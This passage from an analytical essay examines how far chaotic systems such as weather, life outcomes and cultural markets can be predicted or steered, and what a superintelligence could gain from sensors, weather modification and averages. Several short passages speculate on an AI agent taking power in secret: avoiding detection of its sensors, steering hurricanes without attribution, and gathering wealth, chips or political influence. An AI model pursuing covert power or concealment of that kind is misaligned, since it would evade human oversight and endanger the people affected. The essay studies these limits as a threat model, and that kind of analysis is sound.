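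Vonich and Hakim then tried to separate real corrections from overfitting by accepting a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. GraphCast's gain from the new starting states alone fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. Some of the original correction may therefore have been real, although both networks learned from the same records and could make the same mistakes. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result points to a longer natural limit, because they can't distinguish real tracking of the weather from overfitting.

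### What the networks leave out

GraphCast also belongs to a family of models that misrepresent how small errors grow. Selz and Craig (2023) ran copies of Pangu-Weather from starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. In a physics-based model, such small differences grow very rapidly within hours. In Pangu-Weather they grew as slowly as large ones, and after three days the measure of disagreement between the copies was about 100,000 times too small. Taken at face value, this result would mean that the weather has no fixed prediction horizon.

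Newer networks haven't solved the problem. Selz and Craig tested six, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. A few seemed to have a limit on how far ahead they could forecast, but it came from numerical noise. In two cases the noise vanished when the same network ran on a different kind of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four networks designed to produce a range of possible forecasts and found that they also struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors.

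Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the problem to the training data. The records leave out small, fast motions, so a network learns the average effect of those motions on large weather systems but not how quickly they spread errors. As a test, they trained a network to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible because processes like friction erase the details of the past. The network could predict 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forwards.

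Leaving out small-scale detail seems to help with forecasting. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward a day at a time stays useful for 9.3 days, while the version that steps forward an hour at a time shows something like the butterfly effect and stays useful for only 2.0 days. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error, but the number of steps is probably not the whole explanation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a toy system devised by Lorenz, where they controlled exactly what each network saw. Networks that took very short steps but never saw the small-scale variables still mostly lacked the butterfly effect.

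On balance, the evidence favours a ceiling of around two to three weeks for day-to-day weather, though it doesn't prove that one exists. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that a network isn't wrong merely because it disagrees with a conventional simulation, since simulations have faults of their own. Vonich and Hakim did check their forecasts against real weather, but that check is weak because the forecasts already used the weather they were meant to predict. Their tool also lacks the process thought to cause the limit.

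The networks are also a reason to be cautious about declaring something unpredictable. By one earlier estimate, forecasting from past records alone would require about 10³⁰ years of data, because the forecaster would have to find a past day that almost exactly matched the present. Neural networks need only about 40 years of data because they learn general patterns instead of looking for a match. A superintelligence might find more shortcuts like this. So far, however, the networks have made forecasts within the first two weeks more accurate and with less computation, and nobody has used one to make a real forecast of day-to-day weather a month ahead.

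### Predicting how a child's life will go

Nobody can run a society twice from slightly different starting points, so researchers have to measure its predictability by asking people to predict it. The largest such attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

The organisers used a study that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child. They gave 160 teams of researchers the data up to age nine, 12,942 variables in all, along with the results at age 15 for some of the families. For the remaining families, the teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

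The organisers scored each prediction on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best teams.

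Limited data could explain the teams' poor predictions, so the results don't show that children's lives are mostly chance. The teams had results for only about 2,000 families to learn from, far fewer than the number of variables, which made it very hard to tell real patterns from coincidences. The data also left out most of what happens to a child between interviews. The organisers found that the size of the error depended much more on which family a team was predicting than on which method it used, so a cleverer method would probably not have helped much with the same data.

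Richer data may help more. Savcisens and colleagues (2023), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a neural network on Danish government registers, which record events in people's health, work, income and housing to the day. The network predicted early death considerably better than previous methods. The outcome and the country were different, so this doesn't show that the same approach would have predicted the American children's grades.

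For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the American families at length. They separate the error that comes from having too few examples, which data on more families would reduce, from the error that would remain even with unlimited examples of the same kind of data. They conclude that many life outcomes are likely to stay hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

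That conclusion is about the kinds of data researchers can collect. A superintelligence that could read a family's messages and bank records might do better, but it still couldn't learn of an accident that hadn't happened yet. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from uncollected data and how much from later events. Weather simulations are good enough to give at least a rough estimate of that split for the weather, but no simulation of people's lives is.

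### What more sensors could buy

In weather forecasting, the first improvement in measurement adds the most forecast time for the effort. If a superintelligence cut today's starting error to a tenth, it could expect to forecast about three to five days further ahead. Those extra days could matter a great deal to someone planning an evacuation or an invasion.

After that, the returns would shrink quickly. Halving the distance between measurements in all three dimensions takes eight times as many measurements. With Palmer's numbers, the first halving adds 3.5 days to the forecast. The second adds 1.75 days and requires 64 times as many measurements as at the start. Ten halvings would require about a billion times as many and add slightly less than a week in total. The same sensors might be far more useful to an agent that could act on each reading, since it would need to forecast only as far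 as its next correction.

Better data about people might keep improving forecasts for longer, because existing data are so sparse. The Fragile Families researchers visited each family only a few times in 15 years, so data collection could improve a lot before forecasts reach a natural limit.

But measuring something can change it. A satellite can record the light and heat that the atmosphere gives off without disturbing the air, but a network of instruments floating ten metres apart would stir up eddies about the size of those it was meant to measure. By Lorenz's argument, these eddies would eventually affect the whole forecast. A survey that asks parents about eviction may also prompt some of them to find out about their rights.

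People can also notice that someone is watching them. A general who finds a listening device in his office learns that somebody wants his plans, and he can move his meetings or leave the device in place to mislead whoever is listening. An agent that wanted to take power in secret would have to weigh what it could learn from each new sensor against the chance that somebody would find the sensor.

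## Weather modification as a test of intervention

Governments and scientists have tried to change the weather since the 1940s. Von Neumann expected weather control to be routine by the 1960s, but Dyson argued that a small push only turns one unpredictable motion into another. Decades of attempts have not settled the argument, mostly because it was hard to tell whether they had any effect.

### Eight days of hurricane seeding

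Most attempts have used cloud seeding. Some of the water in a cloud stays liquid well below freezing, because ice crystals need a tiny particle to form on. Seeding the cloud with silver iodide provides these particles, so the water freezes and the crystals grow until they fall as snow or rain. Freezing also releases heat, which makes the air rise faster.

From 1962 to 1983, the US government's Project Stormfury tried to use this heat to weaken hurricanes. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring of tall clouds around the calm centre. According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, the plan was to seed the clouds just outside the eyewall so they would grow and compete with it. A new eyewall would then form farther out, and its winds would be slower for the same reason that a spinning skater slows when she stretches out her arms. Even a 10% reduction would have been worthwhile,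 because damage rises steeply with wind speed.

Aircraft seeded only four hurricanes. In *Project STORMFURY*, Weickmann lists Esther in 1961 (before the project formally began), Beulah in 1963, Debbie in 1969 and Ginger in 1971. The aircraft seeded them on eight days in all, and the winds fell by 10 to 30% on four of those days. When the winds did not fall, the researchers blamed faulty seeding or a poor choice of clouds. By that reasoning, almost any results would have supported the hypothesis.

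NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* describes how four of the agency's scientists re-examined the project's results in 1985. They had two reasons to doubt the results. Measurements inside hurricanes had shown plenty of natural ice and very little supercooled water, so the silver iodide had almost nothing to freeze. Intense hurricanes also often replace their eyewalls naturally, so an unseeded storm could change in the way seeding was supposed to make it change.

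The National Weather Service's *Almost Science Fiction* says that proving hurricane seeding works would have taken several hundred experiments. Stormfury's aircraft seeded hurricanes on eight days in eleven seasons. At that rate, 300 days of seeding would have taken about 400 years.

### How much snow does seeding add?

Ordinary clouds are easier to study than hurricanes because there are many more of them. *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a review by the US Congress's investigative office, the GAO, found estimates of extra precipitation ranging from 0 to 20%. The best evidence is for winter clouds over mountains. In a 2017 experiment in Idaho, known as SNOWIE, researchers observed each step of the process, from ice crystals forming in supercooled water after seeding to the crystals falling onto the mountains. The amount of water ranged from 100 acre-feet (about 120,000 cubic metres) for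 20 minutes of seeding to 275 acre-feet (about 340,000 cubic metres) for 24 minutes.

Seeding can make snow fall from a suitable cloud. How much it adds over a winter is harder to measure, because nobody knows how much snow would have fallen anyway. GAO cites a Wyoming trial that chose at random which cases to seed. Across 118 cases, the average increase was 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. A study of seeding in North Dakota from 1977 to 2018 also found an average increase of 3%, but seven of its nine comparisons were inconclusive.

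A standard formula shows why small effects are so hard to detect. Suppose a trial seeds half of its storms at random. Let σ be the natural variation in rainfall between storms and δ the increase due to seeding, both as shares of the average. For an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the trial needs about

N = 31 (σ/δ)²

storms. If rainfall naturally varies by 50%, detecting a 20% increase takes about 200 storms, a 10% increase about 800, and a 3% increase nearly 9,000. Researchers can reduce σ by comparing each seeded area with a similar unseeded area nearby. One person told GAO that such areas are getting harder to find as seeding spreads.

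The evidence from outside formal trials is worse. GAO reports that operators often evaluate their own work, and that some may report only positive results to justify their programmes to sponsors. According to E&E News' *NOAA must ramp up oversight of weather modification, GAO says*, GAO warned in February 2026 that operators may also send the government inconsistent records or none. Inconclusive results had led the US government to cut its funding for weather modification by the 1980s, but many other governments have carried on. At least 50 countries had active programmes in 2015, and China reportedly spent $2 billion on its own between 2014 and 2021.

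### Working backwards from the weather somebody wants

Cloud seeding adds particles to a cloud to get more snow from it soon afterwards, and makes little use of chaos. The meteorologist Ross Hoffman wanted to use chaos to control the weather. He had the idea in 1977, as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Time. In 2002 he proposed controlling the whole world's weather with a series of small, precisely calculated changes. *Controlling the evolution of a simulated hurricane through optimal perturbations* (Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues, 2005) adds the condition that people must first observe and model the atmosphere "sufficiently well".

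Forecasters already had a tool for calculating the changes. Four-dimensional variational analysis, or 4D-Var, looks for the smallest correction to an estimated starting state that makes a simulation agree with later observations. In *A 4D-Var study on the potential of weather control*, Henderson, Hoffman and colleagues (2005) replaced the observations with a goal. They simulated Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, and looked for the smallest temperature changes that would minimise its wind damage. The changes they found made the simulated storm much weaker.

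But the smallest sufficient change may still be enormous, and Henderson and colleagues describe the energy required as "large". For scale, warming a block of air 100 km square and 1 km deep by one degree Celsius takes about 10¹⁶ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in about four months.

Acting earlier should reduce the energy needed, because the effect of a small nudge has more time to grow. But the planner's errors grow just as fast, so an early nudge requires a much better forecast.

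Most simulations of weather control have unintentionally avoided this difficulty. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies compared a controlled simulation with an uncontrolled one and treated the uncontrolled one as the truth, even past the point where anyone could have forecast it. This in effect gave the planner exact knowledge of what would have happened without the intervention.

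### Keeping a butterfly on one wing

Miyoshi and Sun (2022) designed a fairer test in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*. One simulation stands in for nature, and the controller has to steer it using only noisy measurements, like those a forecaster gets.

For nature they used three equations that Lorenz published in 1963 as a very simple model of air heated from below. A graph of the solution looks like a butterfly. The state circles around one wing for a while, then crosses to the other at a moment that is hard to predict. The controller's job was to keep it on one wing. Its procedure was as follows:

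1. Every eight time steps, take a noisy measurement and use it to update three slightly different estimates of the current state.
2. Run a forecast from each estimate for about 300 steps, or four trips around a wing.
3. If all three forecasts stay on the wing, do nothing until the next measurement.
4. If any forecast crosses over, compare it with one that stays. Use the difference between the two as the direction of the push, and push nature by a small fixed amount at each of the next seven steps.
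5. Measure again and repeat.

They did 40 runs of 8,000 steps for each setting and counted a run as a success only if nature never left its wing. The table gives their results for pushes of different sizes, using forecasts of about 300 steps. For comparison, the error in a single measurement was about 1.4 on the same scale, and the error in the controller's estimate of the state was 0.32.

| Size of each push | Push compared with nature's own movement in one step | Successful runs out of 40 |
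| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 3% | 2 |
| 0.03 | 5% | 39 |
| 0.05 | 9% | 39 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 33 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 124% | 21 |

Pushes far smaller than the controller's uncertainty were enough, though seven consecutive pushes of 0.05 add up to about the size of that uncertainty. Larger pushes did worse. The controller sometimes pushed unnecessarily because a forecast predicted a crossing that would not have happened, and these unnecessary pushes did harm only when they were large.

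Control also needed a long forecast, and almost always failed when the forecast covered less than two and a half trips around the wing. Miyoshi and Sun suggest that this is because a crossing takes about 2.3 trips to develop. Small pushes need time to grow, so the forecast has to show a crossing early enough for them to prevent it.

When the controller could measure only one of the three variables, the error in its estimates nearly tripled, but it still succeeded in all 40 runs with pushes between 0.03 and 0.1. Perhaps this was because its forecasts differed more from one another, which let it detect possible crossings sooner.

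*Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) presents a later method that uses the whole set of forecasts to choose each push, whereas Miyoshi and Sun compared only two of them. On the same equations, the later method worked with smaller pushes and shorter forecasts than theirs.

### A simulated cyclone and three past disasters

Sawada and colleagues extended this later method from a three-variable model to a realistic weather model. They simulated an idealised tropical cyclone over a 2,000 km square of ocean, divided into cells 5 km across. As in Miyoshi and Sun's test, the controller had no access to the true state. It had 100 forecasts based on noisy measurements, and every hour for three days it used them to calculate where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea. Water vapour powers the storm by releasing heat when it condenses in the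 eyewall.

A weaker storm has a higher central pressure, so the controller had the modest goal of raising the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. Sawada and colleagues ran the experiment with six settings, from drying nearly all the air around the storm to drying only a few selected cells. The storm weakened under every setting except the most selective. The controller identified patches to dry about 250 km from the centre, upwind of the tallest clouds, although nobody had programmed it with knowledge of how cyclones work.

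The area treated at any one time could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres. An earlier study of cooling the ocean surface concluded that it would take about 100,000 square kilometres, which was not feasible. Treating the smaller area would still be a huge undertaking. The air has to lose about half a gram of water vapour per kilogram up to a height of 500 metres, which is nearly 300,000 tonnes of water over 1,000 square kilometres, and an hour later a different patch may need drying. Sawada and colleagues say they have not shown that anyone could control a real cyclone.

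In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) propose a more ambitious plan to redirect a storm, rather than change its strength, by nudging the winds that steer it, days in advance and far upstream. To find where a nudge would have the most effect, they calculate how fast small differences will grow from the atmosphere's current state over the next few days. This growth rate is a short-term, local version of the Lyapunov exponent.

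The tests used Aurora, a neural network that forecasts the weather. According to Gizmodo, the three test cases were Hurricane Sandy, the 2021 Texas freeze and a band of moist air that contributed to flooding in California in 2022. In the simulations, the nudges moved the hurricane's path away from a major city and made the freeze less severe. They also reduced the moisture flowing into California, but only when conditions upstream were favourable.

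Huang and colleagues report that control took less than 2% of the total energy in their simplified models of the atmosphere. This result doesn't establish how much energy it would take to control a real storm. One of the models represents the jet stream and the eddies around it with a few variables. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) acknowledges that this model leaves out the physics of any real method, such as seeding clouds or heating air with lasers. Huang and colleagues list how to apply the nudges as an open question.

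Japan's national research programme Moonshot Goal 8 has similar aims. According to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), it is exploring ways to make heavy rainfall less intense by 2050. Huang and colleagues describe its aim more cautiously, as showing by 2050 that weather modification is feasible. GAO wrote in 2024 that Japan and Australia were both investigating whether people could suppress tropical cyclones. Miyoshi and Sun's experiment and the cyclone study both came from Japanese institutions and were done entirely in simulation.

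### Finding a strong enough push

Even someone who knew exactly which patch of air to change would need a way to change it. Silver iodide works only in clouds that already contain supercooled water, which is why it had so little chance of working in hurricanes. Some operators seed warmer clouds with salts, which make small droplets merge into raindrops, but GAO reports that scientists understand this method less well. GAO also says that nobody has scientifically demonstrated the other methods being sold or discussed, including lasers, electric fields and cannons that fire sound waves at hail clouds.

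Other ideas are still speculative. In Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system*, Eugenia Kalnay, a meteorologist at the University of Maryland, suggested that operators could briefly alter the drag of wind turbines, but stressed that this was hypothetical. Sawada and colleagues mention spreading a thin chemical film on the sea, which has cut evaporation by up to half in idealised conditions. They don't know how well it would work on a real ocean or how it would affect marine life.

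More intelligence would help find places where a smaller push is enough, as the cyclone controller did. It might also lead to better equipment. But someone would still have to build the equipment, and a superintelligence would need ships and aircraft to get it to the right place at the right hour.

### Errors in the model

In the cyclone experiment, the controller made its forecasts with the same weather model that simulated the atmosphere it was trying to control. Errors in its measurements could make the forecasts wrong, but errors in the model's physics could not. Miyoshi and Sun's controller had the same advantage. A real controller would not have it, because every weather model leaves out some physics and approximates the rest.

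Sawada and colleagues also assumed unusually good measurements, with hourly readings of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km throughout the storm and wind-speed errors of only a tenth of a metre per second.

The tests with Aurora raise a different doubt. Nudging the weather days in advance depends on small differences growing as they do in real air, and none of the six neural networks that Selz and Craig tested reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way. Aurora may do better, but a nudge that works in a neural network should also be tried in a model that solves the equations of physics. Researchers have looked for alternatives because, according to *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, calculating the best time, place and size for a nudge in a full model of the atmosphere takes too much computing to be practical.

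More intelligence would probably help most here. A superintelligence could write better models and find ways to search them for useful nudges with less computation. Weather forecasts would probably still be limited to two to three weeks, so it couldn't choose a nudge now to stop a particular storm next season.

The cyclone controller avoided much of this problem by predicting only an hour ahead before each correction, so errors in the model had just an hour to grow before the next measurement. But the pushes also had little time to grow, which is partly why they had to be so large.

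### Knowing whether it worked

A controller can correct errors without knowing what would have happened if it hadn't intervened, but it has to learn from experience what its interventions do. Stormfury's researchers spent two decades on a method that had little prospect of working, and they couldn't learn what seeding did because a hurricane that weakened after seeding looked the same as one that weakened by itself.

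It is much easier to tell whether an intervention worked in some cases than in others. In Idaho, the effect appeared soon after the seeding and where the researchers expected it. Miyoshi and Sun's results are also clear, because a state that normally keeps switching wings doesn't stay on one for 8,000 steps by luck. It would be hard to tell whether an intervention had moved a single hurricane, because the effect would appear days later and there is no second copy of the storm to compare it with.

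A good forecast can replace the second copy. Suppose forecasters can predict a hurricane's position two days ahead to within 100 km. If a nudge moves the storm by 50 km, they can't tell from that storm alone whether the nudge had any effect. If they could predict the position to within 10 km, the same shift would be obvious. By the formula for seeding trials, reducing the unexplained variation tenfold reduces the number of storms needed a hundredfold, from several hundred to several.

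More intelligence would therefore also narrow this gap, through better forecasts and better-designed trials, but only within the forecast horizon. Beyond it, nobody can say where a particular storm would have gone without the nudge. Measuring the nudge's effect then requires comparing many storms, and only a limited number of hurricanes form each year.

The same uncertainty could help someone act in secret. If an agent did find a way to steer hurricanes, the people in the path of one would find it very hard to prove that it had been steered.

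## Goals that depend only on predictable averages

An insurance company doesn't know whose house will burn down next year. But if it insures a million houses, it can predict fairly well how many will burn, and it needs only that number to set its prices. Some goals depend in the same way on a total or an average over many events, and an agent may be able to reach them even if it can't predict any of the individual events.

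### The casino's edge

An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, of which 18 are red, 18 are black and 2 are green. A gambler who bets one unit on red wins a unit with probability 18/38 and loses it with probability 20/38. On average, the casino gains 2/38 of a unit per bet, an edge of 5.26%. This edge has little effect on a single spin, which the casino still loses 47% of the time.

The total gain from n independent bets, each with an average gain μ and a standard deviation σ, has an average of nμ and a standard deviation of σ√n. Here μ is 0.0526 and σ is almost exactly 1. The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the effect of luck grows only with its square root, because good and bad luck partly cancel.

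| One-unit bets | Casino's expected gain | Standard deviation | Chance that the casino is behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 47% |
| 100 | 5.3 | 10 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 53 | 32 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 526 | 100 | about 1 in 15 million |

A smaller edge works too, but it takes longer. For about a 98% chance of finishing ahead, the expected gain has to be twice the standard deviation, which takes (2/edge)² bets. That is about 1,400 bets with the casino's edge and 40,000 with an edge of 1%. Doubling the edge cuts the number of bets to a quarter, so an intelligent agent that found slightly better bets would save a lot of time.

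(The casino also relies on gamblers not being able to predict the wheel. A reader of Heninger's pinball article points out that people have managed to do so, and a gambler with that skill would bet only on the spins that the casino is likely to lose.)

### From gas to climate

Air molecules collide with one another billions of times a second, and each collision magnifies any error in their predicted paths, as the disks do in pinball, so nobody could follow one molecule for long. But the pressure on the wall of a box combines an enormous number of impacts. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and the share of them in the left half of the box typically differs from one half by about three parts in a trillion. An engineer designing a tyre can therefore ignore the individual molecules. As Heninger and Johnson note, when the statistics of a chaotic motion are predictable, people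 may be able to model the system at a larger scale, where the chaos doesn't affect the result.

Climate, the long-run statistics of the weather, is another example. Nobody can say in January whether it will rain in New Jersey on 20 July, but July will be warmer than January. The difference between the seasons comes from the amount of sunlight, which doesn't depend on the exact state of today's air. A climate forecast estimates how the averages will change if something like sunlight or carbon dioxide changes. The two-to-three-week limit on forecasting daily weather therefore doesn't apply to climate forecasts, although they have errors of their own.

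Dyson points out that no conservation law prevents New Jersey from getting as hot as India. People trust limits like those on New Jersey's temperature mostly because they have held so far, so an agent that changed the atmosphere could not be sure they would still hold.

### Wealth, energy, computing power and knowledge

Many things that are useful to an agent for almost any purpose are totals. The owner of a thousand scattered solar farms can estimate their combined output without knowing which of them will be under cloud on Tuesday. Computer chips fail at unpredictable moments, but someone running a million of them can order about the right number of spares. A trader with a small edge on thousands of unrelated trades can expect to profit overall, much as a casino does. A large laboratory can expect some of its experiments to work without knowing which.

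An AI might also be able to create its own long series of attempts. One of Heninger's readers imagines a pinball player as good as the best human, but who never tires and can play several games in different places at once. This player would win every competition, even though the path of each ball remained unpredictable. Another reader thinks many areas of life are predictable enough that a superintelligence's skill would have no ceiling people could recognise.

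These arguments are plausible, but roulette is an unusually favourable case. The spins are independent, no payout is much larger than the others, and the odds stay the same all night. Averages become much less reliable without these conditions.

### When averages stop being predictable

Suppose 100 gamblers sit at the wheel for 100 spins, and on every spin they all copy the first gambler to choose a colour. They still make 10,000 one-unit bets, and the casino still expects to gain 526 units. But the bets now depend on only 100 independent events, so the standard deviation of the casino's gain rises from 100 units to about 1,000. The casino loses money overall 27% of the time, the same as it would after 100 single bets.

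Even a weak connection can do this if it affects every bet. If the correlation between each pair of bets were only 1%, the standard deviation over 10,000 bets would again be about 1,000 units. More bets wouldn't help much, because even after a million the casino would have about a 30% chance of being behind. Insurers have the same problem with hurricanes. House fires mostly start separately, but a hurricane can damage every house in a town on the same night. Similarly, an agent's million chips might fail one by one for years, then all stop at once because a government cut off their electricity.

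Averages are also unreliable when a few extreme events dominate. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) cites an estimate that major record labels lose money on 90% of the artists they sign, so a few hits have to pay for the rest. In an exaggerated case, each artist costs one unit, one in a thousand brings in 2,000 units, and the others bring in nothing. On average the label doubles its money, a far better edge than the casino's. But if it signs 100 artists, it has a 90% chance of losing everything it spent. Even with 10,000 artists, it would lose money about 3% of the time.

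In some cases, no number of events makes the average predictable. If the chance of an event at least x times the normal size falls only as 1/x, the average never settles, because sooner or later one event is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

The statistics may also drift. If wear on the wheel made red come up slightly more than half the time, instead of 47.4%, gamblers who bet on red would have the edge. The casino would need records of about 1,400 spins to detect a change of that size with reasonable confidence. If the bias shifted every few hundred spins, the casino's records would always be out of date. Heninger and Johnson's non-stationary chaos, as on the pinball table with sliding disks, causes the same problem. An agent can't replace an economy the way a casino can replace a worn wheel.

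### The same 48 songs in eight worlds

We can't rerun history, so it is hard to know whether a hit song would have been a hit a second time. To study this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a music website called Music Lab and ran several separate copies of it. In two experiments, 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

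In each experiment, the site sent about 1,400 visitors at random to an independent group, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. Each of the others went to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. There they could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. In the first experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the second they appeared in a list with the most downloaded at the top.

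The researchers measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has an equal share of downloads and approaches 1 if one song has nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. The table combines results from Salganik and Watts with figures from the original paper's supplement.

| | Experiment 1 (random grid) | Experiment 2 (ranked list) |
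| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of listening to the most popular song, in the eight worlds | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Gini coefficient in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Downloads per person in the eight worlds | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Downloads per person in the independent group | 1.1 | 1.5 |

In both experiments, the songs' success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, whose Gini coefficient was 0.19 in the second experiment. The success of individual songs was also less predictable when people could see one another's choices. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the ranked list than with the grid, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

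Salganik's book *Bit by Bit* reports that the song "Lockdown" by 52metro came first in one world and 40th in another. Watts's 2007 article *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* reports that it ranked 26th in quality, which the researchers judged by its popularity in the independent group. A song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for success.

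A forecaster could still have ruled out some results, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. But Salganik and colleagues conclude that there are limits on predicting success "irrespective of how much skill or information one has." Those limits apply most clearly to a forecast made before anyone has chosen a song. Watts explains that a few early visitors' choices influenced later visitors and eventually became locked in, so someone who watched the early downloads could probably have forecast the results better.

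The totals were much easier to predict. A prediction that the ranked list would produce large inequality would have been right in all eight worlds. By the supplement's figures, people downloaded between 1.1 and 1.5 songs each on average, whether or not they could see what others had chosen. A company that owned all 48 songs could therefore have predicted its total downloads fairly well without knowing which song would win, while a company that owned only "Lockdown" could not have done so.

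However, some changes alter an average and others don't. Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment using the ranked list, with 2,930 people who were mostly older and from a wider range of countries. Inequality was about the same as in the second experiment, but different songs did well. "Life's Mystery", a ballad that had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. The earlier switch from the grid to the list had increased inequality, raising the typical Gini coefficient from about 0.34 to 0.50, but left the songs' average ranking almost unchanged. An agent that relies on an average therefore has to know which changes would affect that average.

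It may also be possible to choose the winner instead of predicting it. *Leading the Herd astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers reversed the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though this did not hold for the market as a whole. But the researchers could do this only because they controlled the numbers that everyone saw.

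Music Lab was a small, artificial market. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and the news media also affect what people choose.

### Which goals qualify

A goal is least vulnerable to unpredictability when it depends on many fairly independent events, none large enough to dominate, and their odds change slowly enough to measure. Generating energy from widely scattered solar farms comes close to meeting these conditions. So does running a large stock of computer chips, but acquiring the chips may depend on a few factories and a few government decisions.

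Wealth is a more doubtful case. Investments often fall in value together, a few of them may produce most of the profit, and other traders can remove an edge by copying it. With knowledge, as in the record business, one discovery may be worth more than thousands of others. A large research programme will almost certainly produce some knowledge, but its planners can't count on a particular discovery by a particular date.

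An agent that is free to choose its means can use averages much more often than one with a specific target. Suppose it has 20 independent projects, each with a 20% chance of success, and needs only one to succeed. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If the agent needs a particular project to succeed, its chance is 20%. One of Heninger's readers remarks that it is foolish to get into situations that require genius when avoiding them would achieve the same result.

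The agent has to check that its projects are independent, because if all 20 need the same permit, they could all fail together. Wealth and energy are useful for almost anything, but the agent may want them for a goal that doesn't depend on an average. For example, it can spend money to improve the odds that a parliament passes a particular law, but the result still depends on a single vote unless the agent can try again the following year.

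## Plans that work across many futures

London's planners have to choose flood defences decades ahead, although nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. They can't plan only for average conditions, because a hundred dry years would not make up for one flood that submerged the city.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call this kind of situation deep uncertainty, meaning that analysts don't know, or the people deciding can't agree on, how the system works, how likely each future is, or how to value the outcomes. At the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, they developed a method called robust decision making. They look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably in many different futures, instead of forecasting the future and finding the best plan for it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes this as using computation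 to get better decisions, not better predictions.

### Regret

Lempert and his colleagues compare plans by their regret, which is the gap between a plan's result in some future and the best result that any available plan would have had there:

regret = best available result in that future − this plan's result in that future

Suppose a seaside town can build a low wall for £10 million or a high wall for £40 million. It can also build a low wall on wide foundations for £15 million and raise it later for another £30 million. Behind a low wall, a moderate rise in sea level would cause £40 million of flood damage, and a large rise would cause £90 million. The table gives the total cost of each plan in millions of pounds, with its regret in brackets.

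| Plan | Small rise | Moderate rise | Large rise | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low wall | 10 (0) | 50 (10) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| High wall | 40 (30) | 40 (0) | 40 (0) | 30 |
| Low wall on wide foundations | 15 (5) | 45 (5) | 45 (5) | 5 |

The wall on wide foundations is not the cheapest plan in any of the three futures, so a planner who trusted a single forecast would never choose it. But in each future it costs at most £5 million more than the cheapest plan.

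The town doesn't need to agree on exact odds either. If a moderate rise and a large rise are equally likely, the wide foundations have the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of a small rise is between about 17% and 86%. Two experts who put that chance at 30% and 70% would recommend the same wall.

A plan with low regret can still fail. If the sea rose high enough to destroy the town whichever wall it had, the low wall would have no regret, because it cost the least. Lempert and his colleagues warn that choosing a plan only by its worst regret can give too much weight to very unlikely disasters. They look for plans with small regret across many futures, and examine the worst cases separately.

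### Finding the futures that break a plan

Robust decision making is a loop:

1. Propose some plans, and list everything uncertain that might affect them.
2. Simulate the plans in a large number of different futures.
3. Search for futures in which the most promising plan has high regret, and find out what they have in common.
4. Amend the plan to deal with them, and test it again.
5. When time or ideas run out, work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another plan became the better choice.

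Lempert and his colleagues demonstrated this on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century, using a simple computer model called Wonderland. They compared plans that differed in how hard governments should push to reduce pollution per unit of economic output, and judged the results by four measures of human welfare.

They began with 16 fixed plans, and each failed badly on at least one measure in a wide range of futures. One, Slight Speed-Up, did too little if the economy grew quickly. Another, Crash Effort, wasted money in futures where the problem would mostly have gone away without intervention.

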